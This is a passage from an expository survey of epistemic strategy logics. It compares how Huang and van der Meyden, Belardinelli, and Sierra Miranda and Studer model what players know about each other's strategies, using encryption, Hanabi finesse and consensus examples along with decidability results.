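Finally, let Σ contain all uniform strategies. Secrecy now holds even in runs where the channel displays the secret, because the attacker cannot rule out that the encryptor is writing s ⊕ k. If we replace K_att by D_{att,σ(enc)}, the requirement fails in those runs. Huang and van der Meyden suggest that an attacker could learn the encryptor's strategy by planting a virus that acts as the encryptor.

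The receiver also needs to know the encryptor's strategy, because otherwise she cannot tell whether the channel shows s ⊕ k or its opposite. A designer who puts all strategies in Σ should therefore state the delivery requirement with D_{rcv,σ(enc)}. The encryptor has 16 deterministic uniform strategies, since he chooses between two actions in each of four situations. Four of them always let a receiver who knows the strategy recover the secret.

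| The channel shows | Receiver who knows the strategy | Attacker who does not | Attacker who does |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ⊕ k | learns s | learns nothing about s | learns nothing about s |
| the opposite of s ⊕ k | learns s | learns nothing about s | learns nothing about s |
| s | learns s | learns nothing about s | learns s |
| the opposite of s | learns s | learns nothing about s | learns s |

A specification with K_att accepts all four strategies, and one with D_{att,σ(enc)} accepts only the first two. The receiver's operator can include the encryptor's strategy whatever the designer assumes about the attacker.

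Wittbold and Johnson used a similar example in 1990 to argue for a stricter requirement, *nondeducibility on strategies*. Whatever the low-security user sees must be compatible with every strategy of the high-security side:

D_∅ ∀x not K_att not e_σ(enc)(x)

D_∅ ranges over all points of all runs. The encryption system violates this requirement, because the encryptor could choose his actions so that the channel always shows 0, and an attacker who sees a 1 can rule out that strategy. The encryptor can therefore use the channel to send messages of his own.

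### An attacker with an accomplice

In a second example, it matters whether the attacker knows the strategy of someone he is working with. A payment processor should erase a customer's card number after each transaction, so that nobody who later breaks in can find it. The processor overwrites the number with a random one, but only after the merchant acknowledges payment. If the merchant takes too long, the processor tells the customer that the transaction is done anyway.

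An attacker who copies the processor's memory after that cannot tell whether he has the real number or a random one. If the merchant has agreed with him never to acknowledge payment, he knows it is real. Huang and van der Meyden express the attacker's ability to rule out some card number x as D_{A,σ(A)} (cc ≠ x) if he acts alone, and as D_{A,σ(A),σ(M)} (cc ≠ x) if he knows the merchant's strategy. Only the second formula detects this flaw. Both include the attacker's own strategy, σ(A), because he can write to his own variables and must be able to tell a number he copied from one he wrote himself.

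The paper also applies the logic outside security. A game has a Nash equilibrium if, in some state, each player's payoff is at least as high as in any other state where her opponent uses the same strategy. For a knowledge-based program, the paper constructs a formula that holds in exactly those runs whose joint strategy implements the program. The construction adds every player's strategy to each knowledge operator in the program's conditions.

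### Decidable because players have no memory

In this logic, a player's actions and knowledge depend only on her current observation. A finite game therefore has finitely many strategies, which an algorithm can enumerate. The complexity of checking a formula depends on which operators it contains.

| Language | Complexity of checking |
|---|---|
| Full logic | EXPSPACE-complete |
| With ∃x and e_i(x), but each temporal operator directly preceded by "in every continuation" or "in some continuation" | PSPACE-complete |
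| All temporal operators and strategies in D_G, but no ∃x or e_i(x) | PSPACE-complete |
| For comparison: the restricted temporal operators and ordinary knowledge, with no reference to strategies | polynomial time |

For the full logic, the algorithm writes out the strategy space, which is exponentially larger than the game, and replaces ∃x by a disjunction over all states of that space. It then runs an ordinary checking procedure, which uses space polynomial in this exponentially large input. In the two PSPACE fragments, the algorithm can instead examine one strategy at a time. The full logic is EXPSPACE-hard even with a single player. The proof encodes an N-digit binary number in her strategy's choices at N special observations. The quantifier ∃x can pick this number, and the formula can compare it with numbers that occur far apart in a run.

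Distributed synthesis for players without memory fits into the third row of the table. Let Σ contain all uniform strategies, let "init" mark the initial positions, and let ψ′ be the specification ψ with the team's strategies added to every knowledge operator. The team can realise ψ under the informed reading if and only if

not D_∅ not D_σ(team) (init → ψ′)

is true, where σ(team) contains the strategies of all its members. For the uninformed reading, we put ψ in place of ψ′. Both problems are therefore decidable in polynomial space, even when the players' views are incomparable and K is negated.

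The same construction works for synchronous perfect recall if each player's component records the whole sequence of her observations and actions. But Huang and van der Meyden point out that checking then becomes undecidable, as it already is for ATL without knowledge operators. The counter-machine proof, for example, relies on a player who remembers how the game reached its current position.

Players can also achieve less without memory. For example, the player with the faulty light can no longer count rounds. When the light is dark, she cannot tell whether the switch is on or off, so none of her strategies realises the specification.

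Security checks have the opposite problem, because an attacker without memory is too weak an opponent. Huang and van der Meyden say that perfect recall would suit the attacker's knowledge better, while knowledge without memory is right for asking what information the payment processor still stores. A system may therefore pass the check and still leak information to an attacker who remembers past observations.

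The complexity results also assume that the input lists every position. A program with n Boolean variables can have 2ⁿ positions. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares listing the positions with describing them by Boolean formulas, for another epistemic strategy logic with memoryless players. When the positions are listed, verification takes at most polynomial space. When they are described by formulas, it is complete for AEXP(poly), the class of problems solvable in exponential time by a machine that may alternate polynomially many times between "some choice works" and "every choice works". Verification from formulas is just as hard without knowledge operators, so the difficulty comes from the strategies.

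### What Belardinelli's players know

*Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (Belardinelli, 2014) also presents a logic called Epistemic Strategy Logic, but its states do not contain strategies. It uses the fixed-assignment clause for K_i, over all reachable states that look the same to i, so players know everyone's strategy when they reason about the future and no one's when they reason about the past. Belardinelli and colleagues still use a clause of this kind.

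In Belardinelli's example, A secretly picks 0 or 1, then B picks 0 or 1, and B wins if the numbers differ. As in matching pennies, B "knows" A's number before A picks it but not afterwards. In Huang and van der Meyden's logic, B doesn't know the number at either point under K_B, but knows it at both under D_{B,σ(A)}.

Belardinelli's strategies can also depend on things that the player cannot see. Belardinelli says that the formula "whatever A's strategy, after A's move B has a strategy with which she knows that she will win" is false, since B does not know A's number. But the formula is true under the paper's definitions, because B's strategy can be to pick 1 if A picked 0 and 0 if A picked 1, and this wins in both states that B considers possible. The formula would be false if strategies had to be uniform.

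### Choosing in the formula or in the model

If the formula determines which strategies a player knows, one specification can treat the same player in several ways. A designer can require that the attacker learn nothing from the channel, and also ask whether he would learn something if he knew the encryptor's strategy. Expressing this in SLK takes two spectators who see the same things but are informed of different strategies. Sierra Miranda and Studer also use the model to determine who knows which strategies, and they can specify this in detail.

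Recording strategies in the state also preserves the usual laws of knowledge. D_G compares components for equality, so anything it yields is true, and if φ is not deducible from G, then it is deducible from G that φ is not. In SLK, a player can "know" falsehoods in histories where someone has departed from a strategy she is informed of. The strategy space has no such histories, because every run follows the strategies recorded in its states.

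However, D_{b,σ(a)} p can be true even if nobody has told b what a's strategy is. The designer has to decide what each player knows and write it into every operator, and an omission is easy to miss. If the encryption specification used D_{att,σ(enc)} in one place and K_att in another, the formula would still be well-formed, but it would describe two different attackers. In SLK, the designer makes the assumption once for every K_a in the specification, and can test the same specification under other assumptions by changing the sets A_a.

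Adding σ(a) to an operator also gives b no new strategies. In SLK, player 2 in matching pennies can copy a coin he cannot see, because uniformity depends partly on the strategies he knows. In Huang and van der Meyden's logic, uniformity depends only on observations. In a formula, player 2's strategy can be chosen to suit player 1's, but no single strategy for player 2 works against every strategy of player 1.

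Changing strategies during play is also awkward, because each run has one joint strategy throughout. A formula that switches b to a new strategy must be evaluated on another run that uses that strategy and passes through the present position. If the new strategy never leads there, no such run exists. When Huang and van der Meyden translate ATL into their logic, they avoid this problem by making every position initial. This is harmless for players without memory. Huang and van der Meyden leave open whether anything similar would work with perfect recall, where a player's state includes a past that her new strategy might not have produced.

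## Knowing that others know a strategy

In SLK, a modeller can decide whether b knows a's strategy, but a always knows what was decided, because the sets A_a are part of the rules of the game. In practice, a may well be unsure whether b knows her strategy, and this can affect her best move. Sierra Miranda and Studer show this with Hanabi, using a logic that distinguishes knowing a strategy from knowing that someone else knows it.

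### A hint meant for somebody else

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes Hanabi as a kind of team solitaire for two to five players. The team tries to build a stack of cards in each of five colours, from rank 1 to rank 5. Each player sees everyone's cards except her own. On her turn she plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint, which points out all of one teammate's cards of a single colour or rank. If she plays a card that doesn't fit on any stack, the team loses one of its three lives. Hints are scarce, with at most 29 in a game in which the team is trying to play 25 cards, and each hint reveals a card's colour or its rank but not both.

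Good players therefore try to convey more than a hint's literal content. Suppose a tells c that one of c's cards is a 2. Players mostly use hints to point out cards that are ready to play, so c will probably play it. But b, whose turn comes before c's, can see that the card is the red 2 and that nobody has played a red 1. The hint makes sense only if b holds the red 1, most likely as the card he drew last. He plays that card without having seen it, and c can then play the red 2, so the team plays two cards for one hint. Hanabi players call this move a *finesse*.

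According to Bard and colleagues, b could work this out without prior agreement by assuming that a means her hints to be useful. Many players prefer to agree on a rule. In H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a guide to one group's conventions, a player who hints that a card is playable promises that the team holds any lower cards still missing. If no card that has already received a hint could be the missing one, a teammate has to play his other cards from left to right until he has kept the promise. Sierra Miranda and Studer also assume conventions, and their model starts from who knows a's strategy, regardless of how they learned it.

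### Information perspectives

An *information perspective* I is a set of sequences of players. Each sequence has at least two members, and no player appears twice in a row because players always know their own strategies. If ba is in I, b knows a's strategy. If aba is in I, a knows that b knows a's strategy. If baba is in I, b knows that a knows that b knows a's strategy.

Write I_a for the set of players whose strategies a knows, which contains a herself and every b with ab in I. The model also needs to represent how much of I is known to a. Her *point of view*, I[a], contains two kinds of sequence:

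- every sequence w such that aw is in I, because a knows that w holds
- every sequence in I that begins with a, because a knows what she herself knows.

For example, if I = {ba}, then I[b] = {ba} but I[a] is empty. Player b knows a's strategy and knows that he knows it, but a does not know this. If I = {ba, aba}, then I[a] = {ba, aba} and I[b] = {ba}. Now a knows that b knows a's strategy, but b does not know that a knows this.

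A *state* is a triple (χ, I, ρ) of an assignment, an information perspective and a history. In this state, a considers another state (χ′, I′, ρ′) possible if four conditions hold:

1. χ and χ′ give the same strategies to the players in I_a.
2. I′ contains every sequence in I[a].
3. ρ ∼_a ρ′.
4. The players in I_a have followed χ throughout ρ, and the players in I′_a have followed χ′ throughout ρ′.

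K_a φ holds in a state if φ holds in every state that a considers possible there. Conditions 1, 3 and 4 serve much the same purpose as the two relations in SLK. Condition 2 is new, and preserves a's information about other people's information in the states she considers possible, so that it is available when evaluating nested knowledge operators.

"Next φ" moves the history one step forward under χ and does not change χ or I. A player can therefore learn about cards during the game, but the model has no way for one player to tell another her strategy.

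### The finesse, position by position

Sierra Miranda and Studer reduce the finesse to two starting positions. In "one", b holds a 1, and in "none" he does not. In both, c holds a 2. Player a sees b's cards, so she knows the starting position, but b does not. Player a can either tell b whether he has a 1 or tell c about the 2. Everyone sees which she does. Let p be the fact that b has a 1.

If b has a 1, player a's strategy is to tell c; otherwise, she tells b. Suppose b has a 1, so a tells c. The table shows whether each possible history is consistent with what b knows.

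| History | Can a's strategy produce it? | Does it look to b like the real one? |
|---|---|---|
| one, tell b | no | no |
| one, tell c (the real one) | yes | yes |
| none, tell b | yes | no |
| none, tell c | no | yes |

If b knows a's strategy, only the real history passes both tests, so K_b p holds, although a has told him nothing about his own cards. If b does not know her strategy, he has to allow for one that gives c the hint in either position, so the last history remains possible and K_b p fails. So far this works like the truthful strategy in the shown-bit game, with the hint to c in place of the digit 1.

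Whether a should now risk the hint depends on I. She needs to know that "next K_b p" is true. Otherwise b may leave his 1 where it is, and c may play the 2 too early, which would cause the team to lose a life.

| I | After the hint, b knows that he has a 1 | Beforehand, a knows that he will |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no | no |
| {ba} | yes | no |
| {ba, aba} | yes | yes |

In the last row, aba is in I, so ba is in I[a] and, by condition 2, in the perspective of every state that a considers possible. Since a sees b's 1 and knows her own strategy, b holds a 1 and a tells c in all of these states. In each of them b also knows a's strategy, so he works out that he has a 1.

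In the middle row, ba is missing from I[a]. So a considers possible a state where b does not know her strategy but everything else is the same, and in that state he does not learn p from the hint. Her hint would work, but she does not know that it would. SLK cannot express this case, because if a is in A_b, then b's knowledge of her strategy is a fixed feature of the game, and K_a next K_b p is true.

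In the model, b knows either all of a's strategy or none of it. For a finesse, b only has to know that a never hints to c when b has no 1. Human players have this kind of partial knowledge of each other's strategies. Bard and colleagues treat a convention as a constraint on a strategy, and they note that nobody could memorise a complete strategy.

Conventions can also be written so that they demand less knowledge about knowledge. H-Group allows a *bluff*, in which a gives c the same kind of hint when b holds some other playable card instead of the missing one. Player b plays it believing that he is completing a finesse. H-Group permits this only if b would play the card even if he had never heard of bluffs, so a must know that b knows the rule for finesses, but need not know that b knows she may break it. The bluffed player is wrong about a's strategy, which cannot happen in the model because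 its players may be ignorant of a strategy but never mistaken about it.

### Nobody can know that a strategy is unknown

Condition 2 requires I′ to contain I[a] but allows it to contain more, so a player always considers it possible that others know more than she is aware of. As long as everyone has followed their strategies, she even considers it possible that all strategies are common knowledge. She can therefore never know that b does not know her strategy, though she can know that he does.

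In the shown-bit game, this affects what a can know about her own secret. Suppose that she is truthful, the bit is 1, and the perspective I is empty. After she shows her digit, b does not know the bit. But before she shows it, a considers possible a state in which ba is in the perspective, and in that state b will read the bit off the digit. So "K_a next not K_b p" is false. It is true in SLK if A_b is empty and a knows her own strategy, because there a can assume that b does not know her strategy. Under Sierra Miranda and Studer's definition, she knows that the secret is safe only if she always shows 0 or always shows 1, the two strategies that hide the bit even if b knows which one she is using. Information perspectives therefore do not reproduce every result of SLK, although Sierra Miranda and Studer describe them as a generalisation of the sets A_a.

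### When a strategy is common knowledge

Player a's strategy is common knowledge in a group G containing her if I contains every sequence of members of G that ends in a. For two players, these sequences are ba, aba, baba and so on forever. The informed reading of van der Meyden and Vardi builds in this common knowledge. With information perspectives, a modeller can instead stop after any number of levels and see what changes.

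Sierra Miranda and Studer do this for *binary consensus*, a standard problem in distributed computing. Each of two players starts with a value, 0 or 1, and they have to agree on a value that at least one of them started with. Agreeing means that the chosen value is common knowledge between them.

Suppose that one player started with 0 and the other with 1, and that they have exchanged these values over a reliable channel, so both values are common knowledge. Player a now chooses either the smaller value or the larger one. She does not announce her choice, and player b cannot see it. Let p be the fact that she has chosen 0, and let her strategy be to take the smaller value. Two theorems together state that p is common knowledge exactly when her strategy is.

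The next table shows what happens when I contains only the first few sequences.

| I | b knows p | a knows that b knows p | b knows that a knows that b knows p | p is common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | no | no | no | no |
| {ba} | yes | no | no | no |
| {ba, aba} | yes | yes | no | no |
| {ba, aba, baba, …} | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The first theorem is that p is not common knowledge if even one of the sequences is missing. Number the sequences w₁ = ba, w₂ = aba, w₃ = baba and so on, and let φ₁ be K_b p, φ₂ be K_a K_b p, φ₃ be K_b K_a K_b p and so on. The proof shows by induction that φᵢ is false whenever wᵢ is missing from I:

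1. If ba is missing, b considers a state possible in which a's strategy is to take the larger value and she has done so. There p is false, so K_b p fails.
2. Suppose the claim holds for wᵢ, and that wᵢ₊₁ is missing. The sequence wᵢ₊₁ is wᵢ with one player, x, added at the front, so wᵢ is not in I[x]. Player x therefore considers a state possible that differs from the real one only in having I[x] as its perspective. By the induction hypothesis, φᵢ is false in that state, so K_x φᵢ, which is φᵢ₊₁, is false in the real one.

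Common knowledge of p would require every φᵢ to be true, so a single missing sequence rules it out, however long that sequence is.

The second theorem is that if a's strategy is common knowledge, so is p. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state reachable by a chain of steps, each to a state that some player considers possible. The proof follows such a chain and shows that in every state along it, a has chosen 0 and her strategy is common knowledge.

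1. Player x knows a's strategy, because it is common knowledge or because x is a. So the strategy is the same in the new state.
2. The history in the new state has to fit that strategy, so a has chosen 0 there too.
3. Take any sequence w that ends in a. If w begins with x, it is in I[x] because I contains w. If not, it is in I[x] because I contains xw. The new perspective includes I[x], so a's strategy is still common knowledge.

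The result depends on a not announcing her choice. If she did, and both players saw it, p would be common knowledge whatever they knew of each other's strategies.

The theorems do not explain how players could come to share a strategy in this sense. Halpern and Moses showed in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that, strictly speaking, practical systems cannot attain common knowledge, and they proposed weaker versions that many systems can attain. Yet common knowledge is a precondition for agreement and coordination, and *Common knowledge revisited* tries to resolve this paradox. In Sierra Miranda and Studer's model, the players never have to attain common knowledge because the modeller writes the infinite set into the initial state. That is reasonable if both players were present when they agreed on the strategy, but much less so if each has received instructions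 separately and is waiting for the other to confirm.

### Which laws of knowledge survive

Logicians usually expect knowledge to obey three laws: what a player knows is true; if she knows something, she knows that she knows it (*positive introspection*); and if she does not know something, she knows that she does not (*negative introspection*). The K of ordinary uninformed semantics satisfies all three because its relation between histories is an equivalence relation, but the relation between states does not have to be an equivalence relation.

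Positive introspection always holds. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove this by showing that if a considers Z′ possible in Z, and Z″ possible in Z′, then she considers Z″ possible in Z. Only the part of the proof about perspectives needs some care. If aw is in I, then aw is also in I[a], because it begins with a. It is therefore in I′, and so w is in I′[a]. If I[a] did not also include the sequences of I that begin with a, a's information about others could disappear after one step.

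Negative introspection fails. In the earlier game where a's move makes either p or q true, but not both, suppose that her strategy leads to p and that I is empty. Player b does not know "next p". But he considers possible a state that differs from the real one only in having the perspective {ba}, and in that state he knows "next p". So he does not know that he does not know it. This is another effect of condition 2, under which a player allows that anyone, including herself, may know more than she is aware of.

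Negative introspection holds again if all strategies are common knowledge, meaning that I contains every possible sequence. Then I[a] also contains every sequence, as does the perspective of every state that a considers possible. No sequence can be added, so if a considers Y possible in Z, she also considers Z possible in Y. If she does not know φ in Z, she considers possible a state X in which φ is false. For any Y that she considers possible in Z, she considers Z possible in Y and X possible in Z, so she considers X possible in Y. She therefore does not know φ in Y, as negative introspection requires.

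The law that knowledge is true needs two assumptions. The first, as in SLK, is that everybody in I_a has followed his strategy, since otherwise K_a φ holds for every φ. The second is that I is *truthful*, meaning that whenever it contains a sequence of three or more players, it also contains the sequence without its first player. The set {aba} is not truthful, because it lacks ba. It describes a player a who is wrongly sure that b knows her strategy. In the finesse, "K_a next K_b p" is then true, because a's reasoning depends only on aba, so a gives the hint. But "next K_b p" is false, so b does nothing. An untruthful perspective is therefore a poor model of knowledge, though it is a fair one of a player who wrongly assumes that her partner uses the same conventions.

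In 2019 experiments, Bard and colleagues observed a related failure in programs that learn to play Hanabi. The programs scored reasonably well with partners they had trained with but were unreliable with unfamiliar ones.

### What an algorithm can check

Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that an algorithm can decide whether a formula with K and "next", but no operator for common knowledge, is true in a given state. The perspective may be infinite, but only a finite part of it affects whether the formula is true. Each K switches to one player's point of view, which removes at most one player from the front of a sequence. If knowledge operators are nested up to k deep, sequences of more than k + 2 players don't affect the result. The formula for the finesse, K_a next K_b p, has depth 2, so sequences of up to four players are enough.

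The histories are bounded too. If the current history has n steps and the formula nests "next" up to m deep, no history longer than n + m steps matters. A game has finitely many positions and actions, so there are finitely many such histories, and strategies differ in finitely many relevant ways. The algorithm can therefore check every case. Sierra Miranda and Studer give no bound on how long that takes, and the number of cases grows quickly. With three players there are 42 sequences of two to four players, so there are 2⁴² different sets of these sequences, which is more than four trillion.

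Hanabi is easier to analyze if strategies are left out. *A Logical Analysis of Hanabi* (Perrotin 2025) uses a simple epistemic logic that needs only finite models to describe how players' knowledge changes during a game, and shows that deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete. Sierra Miranda and Studer point out that this analysis covers knowledge of the state of the game but not knowledge of strategies.

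It is not known whether checking remains decidable with an operator for common knowledge. The argument about bounded length cannot work, because the consensus theorems show that removing a single sequence, however long, can turn a true formula into a false one. In October 2025, Sierra Miranda and Studer suggested considering only perspectives that consist of a finite set together with a list of players whose strategies are common knowledge. Such a perspective has a finite description, which an algorithm would need as its input. A later version of their paper omits this suggestion and lists the problem as future work.

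Adding "until" as well would make matters worse. Under synchronous perfect recall, checking an ordinary finite system takes polynomial space when the language has common knowledge, but becomes undecidable when "until" is added.

The language has no quantifiers over strategies, so it can be used to check whether a given strategy for a would let her rely on b, but it has no formula stating that such a strategy exists. If a specification uses only "next", a designer can still search by hand. Only the first few rounds matter, so the designer can list the finitely many ways of playing them, discard those that are not uniform (the model allows any function from histories to actions), and check the rest one at a time. This search would never end for a requirement such as "always", which applies in every round.

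According to the later version, Luo and Studer are preparing a first extension to strategy logic. A full extension, with uniform strategies and "until", would be undecidable even for hierarchical games, for the same reason as SLK. The decidability proof for SLK with public actions does not carry over directly. That proof relies on the sets A_a being the same in every history, while here each K can introduce a new perspective.
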